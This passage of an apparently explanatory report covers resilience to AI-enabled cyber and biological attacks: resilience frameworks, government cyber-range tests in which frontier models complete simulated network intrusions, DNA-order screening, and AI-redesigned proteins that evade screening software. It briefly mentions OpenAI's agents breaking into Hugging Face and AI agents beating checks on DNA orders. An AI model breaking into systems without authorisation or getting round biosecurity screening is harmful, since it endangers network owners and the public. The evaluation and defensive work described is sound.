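- **Vulnerability** covers background conditions that make harm more likely or worse, such as heavy reliance on digital services.
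- **Coping capacity** covers the means of responding to a shock and recovering just afterwards, such as emergency services and medical stockpiles. It roughly matches absorbing and recovering.
- **Adaptive capacity** covers longer-term measures that make shocks rarer or milder. It includes some that Bengio and colleagues would list under resistance, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, and also "transformative" ones that change a system in a lasting way.

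None of the components can be measured directly, so the assessor first defines each one for a particular risk, using a theory of how the harm would occur, and then chooses indicators that stand in for it. For example, the share of people online can indicate reliance on digital services. The data can come from statistics, outside experts or officials' self-assessments. So far Gandhi and colleagues have covered only cyber risks and chemical and biological risks. They considered including loss of control over AI but found the definitions too undeveloped. They describe their choice of indicators as provisional.

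The trial on Australia shows how much a country's apparent resilience depends on the indicator chosen. The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, places Australia in its top tier for cyber security, yet only 15 per cent of Australian government bodies met the required security practices in 2024. Australia ranks fifth in the world on one part of the Global Health Security Index, but it has 2.5 hospital beds per 1,000 people, against an average of 4.6 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. These figures measure different things, so they do not contradict each other, but a minister could cite only the favourable ones.

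Some indicators are weak substitutes for what they are meant to measure. Gandhi and colleagues use the number of developers on GitHub to represent the supply of security specialists, although most developers do not specialise in security. They also report that the AI model Claude graded one emergency plan B− against a NATO standard. They did not calculate an overall score for Australia, and could not say whether its preparedness was adequate, because they had no defined ideal and no equivalent data from other countries. Their firmest conclusions are that Australia could improve its medical stockpiles, chemical and biological screening and training, government cyber security, and cyber workforce.

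*The National AI Cybersecurity Readiness Metric* (2026) is narrower and more detailed, with 59 indicators in ten areas, from crisis planning to education. Researchers at the University of Oxford's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre (GCSCC) developed it over two years, consulting more than 200 experts and trying it in three countries. Some indicators concern what people do, such as whether the general population follows safe practices. Others require only that a country has given "consideration" to a subject, which a government could do by discussing it without taking further action.

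Companies also affect how exposed a society is. Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*, adapted Gandhi and colleagues' framework to firms that deploy AI agents. They wrote 16 indicators, such as whether a customer can halt an agent and whether the company discloses incidents, and searched 21 public Microsoft documents for evidence on each. Coverage was strongest where resilience work also helps sell products, such as security software, and weaker on emergency shutdown, repairing harm to others and disclosing incidents. The method cannot show whether Microsoft keeps the promises in its documents or takes precautions it does not publish.

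No one has yet shown that a country or company with better scores on these frameworks suffers less harm from AI. Simons and colleagues propose testing this by comparing companies' coverage of the indicators with the number and severity of their incidents. Until someone does, the frameworks are more useful for finding gaps than for ranking countries or companies.

### What opinion surveys add

The 2026 edition also reproduces a World Economic Forum survey on how well prepared people think their countries are for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The survey had 409 respondents from 57 countries, or about seven per country, which is too few to rank most of them. It also measures confidence, which can change independently of preparedness. After a demanding exercise, people may be less confident in their country because the exercise revealed weaknesses, even though the country is now better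 placed to fix them.

The survey behind the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026) was larger. It received 873 responses from 99 countries, and the organisers kept 804. The respondents were executives, academics and cyber security leaders in government and civil society. Of these, 31 per cent had low confidence in their country's ability to respond to major cyber incidents, up from 26 per cent (World Economic Forum, 2026). The press release, *Cyber-Enabled Fraud Is Now One of the Most Pervasive Global Threats* (2026), describes the same result as low confidence in the response to attacks on critical infrastructure, which is narrower.

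The rise is weak evidence of a change. Different people answered in the two years, and even if the organisers had drawn both groups at random, chance alone could produce a gap of about five points. Surveys like this one are better for learning where people expect trouble. If a government rates its hospitals as ready and the people who run the hospitals' computers disagree, the disagreement is worth investigating.

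### What evidence is missing

Bengio and colleagues identify two gaps in the evidence. First, researchers know too little about the risks themselves, partly because methods for measuring what AI can do are still immature, and partly because few studies follow AI after it is deployed in banks, schools or hospitals. Several AI companies have begun to publish data on how people use their models, but much remains unknown. Second, there is little evidence that resilience measures work, even for risks that researchers understand fairly well.

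More data would narrow the first gap. The second is harder to close for disasters, because a society can go a long time without one even if its defences are weak. By a common statistical rule, if an event has not happened in *n* years, one can be 95 per cent confident only that its yearly probability is below about 3/*n*. Thirty years without a disaster therefore cannot rule out, at that level of confidence, a disaster that happens once in a little over ten years on average.

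Showing that a measure reduces the risk is even harder. Suppose a disaster occurs once in 50 years on average and a measure halves that rate. The chance of no disaster in the next 50 years is about 37 per cent without the measure and 61 per cent with it, so 50 years without a disaster would be only weak evidence that the measure works. Combining the records of 100 countries would help if their disasters were independent, but a pandemic or a flaw in widely used software may strike all of them at once and count as little more than one event.

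Deliberate attacks make testing harder still. An attacker who gives up leaves no record, so a measure that deters people may appear to do nothing, and attackers change their methods once they learn how a defence works. Better reporting can also raise the number of reported incidents while harm falls, so anyone who judges a measure by that number might drop it just as it starts to work.

### Substitutes for waiting

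Planners can't wait for a disaster to test each measure, so they have to rely on partial tests. An exercise works best when it tests a particular function and produces a number. To test absorption, a hospital could run for a day without its booking and laboratory systems, count the delayed treatments and record how long staff took to switch to paper. If the organisers let participants assume that telephones and suppliers still work, they will miss the kind of failure that delayed flights after Hurricane Sandy.

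Planners should also check that exercises and training take place. Gandhi and colleagues cite a survey of six hospitals in Queensland, Australia, which found that only two had trained for chemical or biological incidents in the previous 12 months. Six hospitals are too few to represent a country, but the result is better evidence about readiness than the existence of a national plan.

In a red-team test, people try to defeat a measure as a real attacker would. OpenAI did this when it retrained its own gpt-oss models for harm. Bernardi and colleagues want institutions that would similarly look for society's weaknesses to AI before an attacker does.

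A bank could have testers use AI to prepare 100 fraudulent payment requests and mix them with real ones. It should record how many get through, how much each attempt cost the testers, and how many honest customers the check delays, because a check could stop all fraud by blocking every request. If all 100 fraudulent requests fail, the rule about quiet years implies that the true success rate could still be as high as 3 per cent, so a criminal who sends 10,000 could get up to 300 through. New testers should repeat the exercise after each fix, because the previous testers know only the tricks they have already tried.

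Some tests are natural experiments, in which researchers compare people affected by an unplanned event with people who were not. In July 2024, a faulty update from the American security company CrowdStrike disabled computers around the world. Gandhi and colleagues report that it disrupted banks, airlines, police, media and telecommunications in Australia and cost more than 1 billion Australian dollars. The outage revealed how many services depended on one supplier, but the total loss does not show which preparations helped. To find that out, researchers would need to compare affected companies that had practised working by hand with similar affected companies that had not.

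Research on disasters and health offers many more cases, including the storm in New York. The findings apply best when AI changes the cause of a shock but not the response needed. A hospital without electricity needs a generator whether a storm or an AI-assisted attack cut the power. The findings are less reliable for measures that an intelligent opponent will try to get round, because a storm does not change its behaviour to avoid defences. Planners could therefore rely more on past research for absorption and recovery, and spend more of their testing budget on resistance.

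### Revising the choice

Bengio and colleagues illustrate the whole cycle with the observe-orient-decide-act loop, a decision-making model that US Air Force officer John Boyd developed from studying air combat. Their version comes from a 2012 article in a home health care journal. A labour ministry using the loop would observe vacancies and benefit claims, then orient by working out what the figures mean, such as whether AI or a recession caused a fall in hiring. It would decide which programme to try, act by running a pilot, and observe again to see what changed.

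A wrong theory can do the most damage during orientation. If officials mistake a recession for automation, they may retrain people for new occupations when their old jobs would have come back. Before acting, they should ask what each explanation predicts. A recession would reduce hiring in many occupations, while automation should reduce it mainly in occupations whose tasks AI can do.

AI changes so quickly that it is hard to test measures and adjust them in time. If a retraining trial recruits for six months and follows people for a year, its results describe a labour market that is already out of date, while new capabilities reach open-weight models within months. Early signs, such as how many trainees get job interviews in the first three months, let the ministry adjust a course while the trial continues. The later results should still decide whether the programme continues, because interviews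 do not always lead to paid work.

Bernardi and colleagues say that monitoring should lead to a decision to expand, change or drop a measure. Dropping a measure is difficult once it has staff and supporters, and the evidence dilemma in the 2026 edition includes the danger of entrenching an ineffective one. A government can reduce that danger by setting the conditions for continuing a measure in advance. For example, it could fund the retraining pilot for two years and let the funding lapse unless trainees do better than the comparison group by a margin published before the first course began.

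## Hardening computer systems and critical services

Many organisations have long used the measures that Bengio and colleagues list against AI-enabled cyberattacks, so planners know more about these measures than about most other resilience measures. The evidence is much better for some of these measures than for others.

In a typical attack, the attacker looks for a target with a weakness, gets into one account or computer, spreads to others, and then carries out the goal of the attack. In a ransomware attack, the goal is to encrypt the victim's files and demand money to unlock them.

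A protection helps only at the stages of an attack it acts on, so defenders need to know how attacks usually begin. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber security agency, covered this in its annual report for the year to August 2026. According to ITPro's *AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had*, 88 per cent of incidents in large organisations began when an attacker exploited a public-facing application or remote service, sent a phishing message or misused a valid account. Better logins help mainly against phishing and misused accounts, while finding and fixing flaws helps protect applications and remote services.

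### Keeping attackers out

Multi-factor authentication requires a second proof of identity at login, such as a code from a phone, so an attacker needs more than a stolen or guessed password to get in.

Of the measures discussed here, multi-factor authentication has the most clearly measured effect. *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* (2023) examined business accounts with suspicious activity on a Microsoft login service. More than 99.99 per cent of the accounts with multi-factor authentication stayed secure during the study. It cut the risk of compromise by 99.22 per cent overall and by 98.56 per cent for accounts with leaked credentials. The true effect could be somewhat smaller, because Microsoft was studying its own product and organisations that turn on multi-factor authentication may also be more careful in other ways.

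Multi-factor authentication is less effective against attackers who target a particular person. SC Media cites research by Google and two American universities that associated it with stopping up to 100 per cent of automated attacks and 99 per cent of phishing, but only about 66 per cent of targeted attacks. A determined attacker can build a fake login page and pass the victim's code to the real site within seconds. If AI lets a criminal target 1,000 people a month instead of 100, successful attacks would rise from about 34 to 340 a month, even though the protection is no weaker.

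The NCSC recommends passkeys where possible. With a passkey, the user's phone or computer holds a secret key that works only with the genuine site, so a fake page collects nothing useful. But no login check stops an attacker who gets in through a software flaw without logging in.

Vulnerability assessment is meant to find security flaws before attackers do. An organisation lists its computers and programs, scans them for known flaws and unsafe settings, and fixes the most dangerous ones. This can stop an attacker from getting in, or from moving between machines once inside.

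The effect of hardening is difficult to measure because nobody knows which of the repaired flaws an attacker would have used, but organisations can count the flaws they find. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) spent two weeks using several leading AI models to look for unsafe settings in a test copy of its research platform. AISI reports that its staff found and fixed several real problems, including one that let an attacker impersonate other users. Even a body that specialises in AI and security had therefore overlooked a serious flaw, and the exercise couldn't show how many others remained.

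A security assessment fails most simply when a computer is missing from the list of systems to check. It also fails when an organisation receives a long report and fixes few of the problems in it.

### Containing an attack and recovering from it

Network segmentation divides a network into sections and restricts traffic between them. This limits where an attacker can go after getting in. In an undivided network of 1,000 computers, an attacker who controls one can try to reach the other 999. If the network is split into 20 equal sections with no traffic between them, the attacker can reach only the other 49 in the same section.

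In practice, the sections of a divided network need some connections between them, and an attacker could get through any of these. One wrong setting can also undo the separation, as AISI discovered in a test network it had built with help from SpecterOps, an American security company. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes how a badly configured router let an AI model make its connections appear to come from inside the network, so it could reach protected services without first breaking into the outer computers.

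Automated shutdown cuts off an infected machine without waiting for a person to decide. Software might do this when a laptop starts encrypting thousands of files in a few minutes. The main advantage is speed, since the shutdown happens while the attacker is still spreading or doing damage.

False alarms are the main drawback of security software that automatically shuts down or disconnects machines. If each of a hospital's 2,000 machines has one false shutdown every five years, the hospital has 400 a year, more than one a day. An attacker could also set off the alarms on purpose to cause an outage. The CrowdStrike failure of 2024 showed that security software can itself disable the computers it protects. A hospital might therefore let software disconnect an office laptop but require a person's approval for a machine that keeps a patient alive.

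Offline backups help at the last stage, when the victim rebuilds what the attacker has destroyed. They have to be offline because an attacker who controls the network can encrypt or delete any backup connected to it. However, backups don't protect against data theft, so a criminal who has copied patients' records can still threaten to publish them.

Backups also fail when restoring them takes too long. Copying 200 terabytes at 500 megabytes a second takes more than four and a half days, not counting the time needed to check that the programs work. The copies may themselves contain the intruder's changes. If an attacker was in the network for 30 days before striking and the organisation keeps only 14 days of backups, it may have no clean copy left.

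The International AI Safety Report gives no figure for how much harm segmentation, shutdown or backups prevent. An organisation can partly make up for this by measuring how long its staff take to isolate a section of the network and to restore one important service on clean machines. If a hospital's pharmacy system takes three days to restore but staff can manage on paper for only one, managers learn before an attack that the backup is inadequate.

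### Getting organisations to use the measures

Incentives help indirectly, by increasing the number of organisations that use measures that block a stage of an attack. This can matter more than improving the measures. According to SC Media, only 22 per cent of customers of Microsoft's login service had adopted strong authentication in December 2021.

If those customers are equally exposed and the measure cuts an organisation's risk by 99.22 per cent, as in the Microsoft study, adoption by 22 per cent reduces the total risk by about 22 per cent. Raising adoption to 80 per cent would reduce it by about 79 per cent. Making the technology perfect without raising adoption would barely reduce the risk further.

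Insurers can charge careful organisations less, and governments can require their suppliers to meet a standard such as Cyber Essentials, a British scheme for protection against common online threats. These incentives work badly when they reward paperwork. For example, a company may pass an assessment because it has a backup policy, even though nobody has tried to restore a file. An insurer or buyer could instead ask when the company last restored its data successfully and how long it took, which is more informative and harder to fake.

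According to ITPro, NCSC chief executive Richard Horne blames the weaknesses that AI is now exposing on years of postponed maintenance and a failure to take basic precautions. If he is right, much of the available improvement would come from getting organisations to do things they already know about.

### Systems that nobody can patch quickly

Hospitals, utilities and local councils depend on equipment that their staff cannot update at short notice. A hospital scanner may run on an operating system that its maker no longer supports. A water company may be unable to stop a pump controller for maintenance, and a small council may have nobody to do the work. ITPro notes that the energy sector still has many old systems that were not designed to connect to the internet, and that some old industrial equipment cannot support modern security controls. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) puts part of the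 blame on "tech on the cheap".

The NCSC advises organisations to replace or take offline any internet-facing system that they cannot scan, patch or monitor. Until they do, they should assume that an attacker may already have broken in.

A hospital can take a scanner that has a security flaw offline without switching it off. It can put the scanner in a separate section of the network, behind a gateway that lets it send images to one server and blocks everything else. Remote attackers could then no longer connect to the scanner directly, but the flaw would remain, and an engineer's infected laptop could still carry an attack past the gateway.

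Full disconnection is safer but slows work. If carrying images by hand adds ten minutes for each of 60 patients a day, the hospital loses ten hours of staff time daily. That may be reasonable for a few weeks during an attack but not for the five years until the hospital can afford a new scanner. When money for replacements is short, it makes sense to start with the systems that attackers can reach most easily and whose failure would hurt the most people.

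### What AI changes

In February 2026, the International AI Safety Report stated that AI systems could not reliably carry out long, multi-step attacks because they ran irrelevant commands, lost track of what they had done or failed to recover from simple errors. Nobody had reported a real-world attack carried out entirely by AI, although one AI developer had described an intrusion in November 2025 in which AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work.

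AISI's tests since then show how quickly this limit has moved. AISI had built "The Last Ones", a simulated company network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, and estimated that a human expert would need 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The model completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

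In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model finished 6 of 10 attempts. That version was also the first to complete "Cooling Tower", a simulation focused on the computers that control industrial machinery.

| Published in 2026 | Simulated network | Model | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
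| May | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May | Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| December | Zero Energy | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| December | Zero Energy | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | Every completed run |
| December | Zero Energy | OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

With only ten attempts, chance alone could easily produce the difference between three successes and six. The first completion of Cooling Tower makes it more likely that the improvement is real. A small gain in reliability at each step can also greatly increase the chance of completing a long attack. If the 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model would need to succeed at each step about 96.3 per cent of the time to finish three attacks in ten, and about 98.4 per cent of the time to finish six.

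In the simulation, the model started with access to the network, so it did not have to break in. The network was small and weakly defended, no one was monitoring it, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, vulnerable networks on its own, but that the test could not show how it would do against well-defended ones.

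Active defenders could make a large difference. Suppose security staff have a 5 per cent chance of noticing and stopping the attacker at each of the 32 steps. They would stop about 81 per cent of attacks before the end, reducing a model's completion rate from 60 per cent to about 12 per cent. This assumes that the chances are independent, which favours the defenders, because an attacker who knows how to avoid one alarm can probably avoid others.

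AISI next built a harder network, Zero Energy, which represents a company doing sensitive commercial research. It has stronger security controls and, unlike The Last Ones, no deliberately planted way in. The models began with a connection to the network but no login for its Windows systems. They had to obtain a scrambled form of the password of the research section's chief administrator. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run.

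Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the people who built the network had spent five months on it and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security. An attack of that length starting at 6 p.m. would end at about 9.20 the next morning, leaving a company whose security staff work only office hours little time to respond.

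Zero Energy's computers had automatic protection, but again no people or AI systems responded to the attack. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards and switched off a built-in Windows security feature that didn't work well in the simulation. The badly configured router also gave the models an easier start than AISI had intended.

In other ways, the test was harder than many real attacks, because the network had no employees to trick and no forgotten old machines. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports the NCSC's view that the test network may be more secure than many working company networks. AISI regards the results as a minimum because the models did original security research that it had not seen from AI before, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

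Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some share of British company networks on their own. But he warned against treating the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team. He advised organisations to review any risk assessment from 2025 or earlier and to fix flaws within hours, though he acknowledged that none of this advice was new.

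The Jakarta Post reports recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. "AI-assisted" can mean anything from using AI to write a deceptive email to having it run the whole intrusion, so these cases do not show that attacks like those in the tests are already happening.

### From finding a flaw to installing the fix

Defenders can use the same abilities to repair software. The work has four steps:

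1. Find a possible flaw, by reading the program's code or feeding it unusual inputs.
2. Confirm it, usually by producing an input that makes the program fail.
3. Write a patch, and check that the failure has gone and everything else still works.
4. Install the patch on every affected machine.

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested the first three in its AI Cyber Challenge, a competition in which teams built AI systems to find and repair flaws in real software. The organisers planted flaws so they could count how many the systems caught.

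Bengio and colleagues credit one system with finding 77 per cent of the flaws planted in a DARPA competition. DARPA's results for the August 2025 final give this as the combined figure for the seven finalists, which found 54 of 70 planted flaws and patched 43. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and supplied patches for 11. The average cost was about $152 per task, which is low compared with expert labour. But a patch that passes a competition's tests still has to satisfy the software's maintainers, and then someone has to install it.

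Google's Big Sleep is an AI agent that helps security researchers find unknown flaws. It found a serious memory flaw in a widely used database program. Google says Big Sleep also directly foiled an attempt to exploit another flaw in 2025. That would be a better sign of its value than a count of discoveries, but the evidence comes from Google itself.

Much old software is written in C, a programming language that lets a faulty program read or overwrite memory it should not touch. DARPA's TRACTOR project aims to remove this class of flaws by automatically translating C programs into Rust, a language whose tools reject most such code. A translated program must still do everything the old one did, including undocumented behavior that users rely on. It may also be too large or too different to run on an old pump controller. TRACTOR may therefore help with software that is still actively maintained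 sooner than with abandoned equipment.

Finding flaws has sped up more than any other step in securing software. The Singapore Consensus, by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, reports that new AI capabilities increased the number of real flaws found in some critical software by more than 1,000 per cent. Installing an update depends on people to test it, find a time when they can interrupt the service, and deal with anything that breaks.

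The table shows what can happen when software flaws are found five times faster but a hospital installs fixes no faster than before. In this example, one flaw in ten is serious.

| Invented figures | Before AI | With AI, fixes installed in order of arrival | With AI, serious flaws fixed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| New fixes each month | 20 | 100 | 100 |
| Fixes installed each month | 20 | 20 | 20 |
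| Fixes waiting after six months | 0 | 480 | 480 |
| Serious flaws among them | 0 | 48 | 0 |

The hospital can deal with all the serious flaws without hiring anyone if it knows which ones they are. AI may therefore help it more by ranking flaws than by finding more. Software makers can also combine many fixes into one update, so the hospital can install 100 fixes in only a few updates.

Delay in installing a published patch is dangerous because attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program, find the flaw, and work out how to attack anyone who has not updated. If that takes them 20 days and a hospital needs 30 days to install the patch, the hospital is exposed for 10 days. If AI cuts the attackers' work to one day, the hospital is exposed for 29 days. Installing the patch sooner shortens this period, but finding the flaw sooner does not.

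Some large companies are trying to combine finding, confirming and fixing software flaws into a single process. OpenAI says it has built a "Defense Factory" that does this continuously for its own systems. A technology company can do this because it controls much of its own software, whereas a hospital buys most of its software and has to wait for vendors to supply patches.

### Early access for defenders

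AI companies can also give defenders a strong model before attackers have anything similar. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. TechInformed's *OpenAI expands cyber AI access for vetted defenders* reports that Anthropic did not plan to make the model generally available. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* reports that participants received a much stronger version than the one in some early published tests, so those tests understate the capabilities of the model participants had.

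OpenAI chose wider access, opening its trusted access programme in April 2026 to thousands of individual defenders whose identity it had verified and hundreds of teams protecting critical software (*Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense*, 2026). It also began offering them a version of GPT-5.4 with looser restrictions on cyber security work. Ordinary safeguards can hinder defenders because a request to test whether a flaw is real may look just like a request to exploit it.

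OpenAI's Daybreak programme is meant to reach organisations with less money. The company has committed $1 billion in subsidised access over six months, and local governments, operators of critical infrastructure, community banks, charities and maintainers of open-source software can apply. Supporting open-source maintainers is sensible because OpenAI estimates that 70 to 90 per cent of modern software uses open-source code, and many important projects have only a small team. But AI can also add to that team's work if it produces hundreds of reports to check.

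Hospitals, schools and water companies often lack the staff to use such a model even when it is free. OpenAI plans to reach them partly through companies that manage security for many clients. TechInformed points out that this makes those companies responsible for more of the oversight. These companies are also attractive targets, because an attacker who takes over the tools they use to manage clients' computers may reach all the clients at once.

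Anthropic's approach keeps the model away from more attackers than OpenAI's does, but also from most defenders. OpenAI's reaches more defenders, but with thousands of users, a criminal is more likely to deceive the identity check or steal an account. *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that OpenAI reserves the right to limit or withdraw access when it detects misuse. Doing so could stop further misuse but would not repair damage already done to a network.

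Results are harder to find than announcements. AISI noted in May that defenders had reported significant advances in using recent models to find flaws, and the elevenfold increase in the Singapore Consensus also suggests progress. But OpenAI's figures for users and dollars measure how much access it offers, not how much safer anyone has become. A better measure would be the share of affected machines patched 30 days after a flaw is found. If more hospitals apply to Daybreak than OpenAI can help at once, it could choose the first group by lottery and compare their patching with that of the hospitals still waiting.

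### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Bengio and colleagues consider it uncertain how AI will shift the offence-defence balance in cyber security. Several of the arguments favour attackers. Defenders have to protect every way into a network because an attacker needs only one. Attackers can also tolerate unreliable tools. A criminal can use an AI tool that crashes one target in ten, but a hospital could not run it on its own systems. Bengio and colleagues note that AI security tools have no standard quality tests, which makes defenders in critical sectors slow to adopt them. Attackers who use open-weight models can also avoid monitoring by AI companies.

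Defenders also have advantages. AI finds flaws more reliably when it can read a program's source code, which the maker of a commercial product has and most attackers do not. This advantage disappears for open-source code, which anyone can read. A maker can also search for flaws before it sells the product, when no attacker has a copy. One patch then protects everyone who installs it, while an attacker has to break into each target separately and avoid detection at every step.

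AI's advantages for defenders mostly help software makers and organisations that install updates quickly. An organisation with old equipment and few staff gains little from them, but attackers can still use AI to find its weaknesses. AI may therefore make a large software company safer and a district hospital less safe. Governments need to know about this difference, which an average across the two would hide.

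OpenAI argues that defenders are ahead for now. Its president, Greg Brockman, made this case in *The Defender's Window* in August 2026, shortly after OpenAI's own agents had broken into Hugging Face. He saw the incident as a preview of what ordinary attackers would soon be able to do and urged organisations to improve their security at once. OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* also says that defenders have a head start. On this view, companies control access to the strongest models for a time, so defenders can use them to repair software before most attackers have anything as good.

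OpenAI gains if people accept this argument, because it sells the models it advises defenders to use, and organisations that begin with subsidised access may later pay for it. But AISI, a government body with nothing to sell, also wrote in May of a "critical window to build resilience".

The claim is weaker for defenders as a whole, because only those who can access the models and install the resulting fixes have a head start. OpenAI itself writes that attackers can already run long operations with open-weight models, so the head start may be partly gone for flaws that such models can find.

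Haigh expects open-weight models to match Astra's cyber abilities during 2027, based on AISI's estimate of the open-weight lag. A company that can patch its systems within days can benefit from that delay. A health service that began an 18-month replacement of its old software in December 2026 would not finish until June 2028. Long before then, it would need to isolate its most exposed machines and practise working without them.

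## Blocking and containing biological attacks

Unlike a cyberattack, which an AI model can plan and carry out through a computer, a biological attack requires a person to obtain materials and equipment, produce the pathogen or toxin, and release it. A supplier, a colleague or the police may notice and stop one of these steps, regardless of which AI model the attacker used.

The International AI Safety Report gives another reason to build defences outside AI models. People can also use specialised tools trained on biological data, for example to design proteins, and most of these tools are open-weight. One survey of 375 such tools found safeguards of any kind in only 3 per cent. Another study found that 23 per cent of the best-performing tools had high potential for misuse and that 61.5 per cent of those were fully open source, so about one in seven of the best-performing tools had high potential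 for misuse and was freely available. Researchers use the same tools to develop drugs and vaccines, so restricting them would slow medical research.

The physical steps may also become easier. *BioFirewall* (2026), a proposal for checking biological designs before anyone orders them, describes a test in which AI agents did better than the median expert at tasks that included designing DNA fragments and evading the checks on DNA orders. A laboratory robot then followed the models' instructions and assembled DNA with the expected sequence. Assembling DNA correctly is far from building a working weapon, but robots could reduce the manual skill that laboratory work requires.

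### What novices achieved in a laboratory

Written tests suggest that AI could help a beginner a great deal. According to Bengio and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 per cent of experts at troubleshooting virology procedures. In one study, models without safeguards helped people substantially more than the internet alone did with tasks that stood in for acquiring a biological weapon. Earlier studies had found little or no effect, but they were small and used older models.

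Hong and colleagues published a more direct test in February 2026. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work either with AI models or with the internet only, on tasks that resemble the laboratory work of making a virus. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6 per cent) in the internet-only group.

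Too few people finished for the trial to show which group did better. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a 9 percentage point drop in the completion rate with AI to a 6 point rise, which would nearly double it. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. For example, 68.8 per cent of them grew cells, compared with 55.3 per cent of the other group, although chance could explain that gap too. The trial is good evidence against a very large effect, because if AI had enabled half of the beginners to finish, a group of 77 would easily have shown it.

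The participants used models from mid-2025, so newer models could have a larger effect. The result also applies only to beginners. A trained biologist might gain more from AI, having the manual skills to act on good advice. On the other hand, the trial left out much of what an attacker would have to do, such as obtaining restricted materials and releasing the pathogen. Governments could learn more by repeating the trial with each generation of models and with enough people to detect a doubling of the completion rate. If the starting rate were about 6 per cent, that would take roughly 350 to 400 people in each group.

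### How a company checks a DNA order

Scientists rarely make long pieces of DNA themselves. They send the sequence, a string of letters, to a company that makes the molecule and ships it to them. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* describes this step as a choke point because it is where a digital design becomes physical. In Bernardi and colleagues' terms, screening these orders helps society avoid a harmful use by limiting access to something the attacker needs.

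A careful company handles an order in five steps:

1. The customer submits the sequence and gives a name, an institution and a delivery address.
2. The company checks that the person and the institution exist and have a plausible reason to buy DNA.
3. Software compares the sequence with databases of genes from dangerous pathogens and toxins.
4. If it finds a match, a specialist examines it and asks the customer about the intended use.
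5. The company makes the DNA or refuses the order, and may refer a suspicious case to the authorities.

The specialist is needed because a match does not prove bad intent. A laboratory developing a vaccine may need a gene from the target virus, and dangerous organisms share many harmless genes with their relatives. Gammack, whose company makes synthetic DNA, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that screening is costly, delays some orders and occasionally means turning away revenue.

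False alarms account for much of this cost. Suppose companies receive a million orders a year, of which ten are dangerous, and the software flags 97 per cent of the dangerous orders and 1 per cent of the harmless ones. Specialists then have to review about 10,000 orders to find the nine or ten dangerous ones. At half an hour each, the reviews take about 5,000 hours a year, or the work of about three full-time employees. The cost is manageable, but a reviewer who sees a thousand harmless orders for every dangerous one may stop looking closely.

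### Where screening can fail

Some companies do not screen orders. Many of those that do belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group with a common screening protocol, but membership is voluntary. Gammack points out that a company that skips the checks may win orders that a careful competitor refused.

Partial coverage is less useful for DNA screening than for multi-factor authentication. An organisation that adopts multi-factor authentication is safer whatever others do, but if 80 per cent of DNA companies screen their orders, a determined buyer can look for one that doesn't. The last few companies to join may therefore add more protection than the first.

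A customer can also divide a sequence into pieces that each look harmless. A company can compare a customer's orders over several months, but it does not know what the customer has bought elsewhere. According to *Biosecurity 2026* (Graham, Keay and colleagues, 2026), the US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls for a way for companies to share data about potentially fraudulent or malicious customers. Such a system would need to protect honest customers' sequences, which are often trade secrets.

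Benchtop synthesisers let customers make DNA in their own laboratories without ordering it from a company. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns that these machines bypass checks on the sequence and the customer, as well as any monitoring across orders. Manufacturers could vet buyers and build screening software into the machines, but a laboratory may later sell its machine, and a skilled owner may be able to disable the software.

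### The test with redesigned proteins

Screening software looks for sequences similar to known threats. AI can weaken this method because a protein's function depends largely on its shape, and different sequences can produce much the same shape. An AI design tool can therefore rewrite a protein's sequence so that it no longer resembles the original, but the protein may still work.

In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, published in *Science*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) used open-source AI tools to generate variants of known dangerous proteins and tested whether four screening systems would detect them. According to Heise's *Potentially dangerous AI-generated proteins are not always recognised*, they generated more than 75,000 variants. The software missed thousands of them.

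The researchers then worked with the software's makers to improve it. GlobalSpec reports that in a second trial the updated systems caught 97 per cent of the most dangerous sequences. The team had described the problem in a technical report in October 2023 and published the full study two years later, after the companies had begun using the improved software. Cyber security researchers similarly give software makers time to fix a flaw before announcing it.

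The test was run entirely on computers. Nobody made the proteins, so nobody knows how many of the variants would have worked, and some of the sequences the software missed may be harmless. But the variants all came from proteins already on the lists, and an outside expert quoted by the Science Media Centre thinks it is harder to predict dangerous proteins that do not exist yet.

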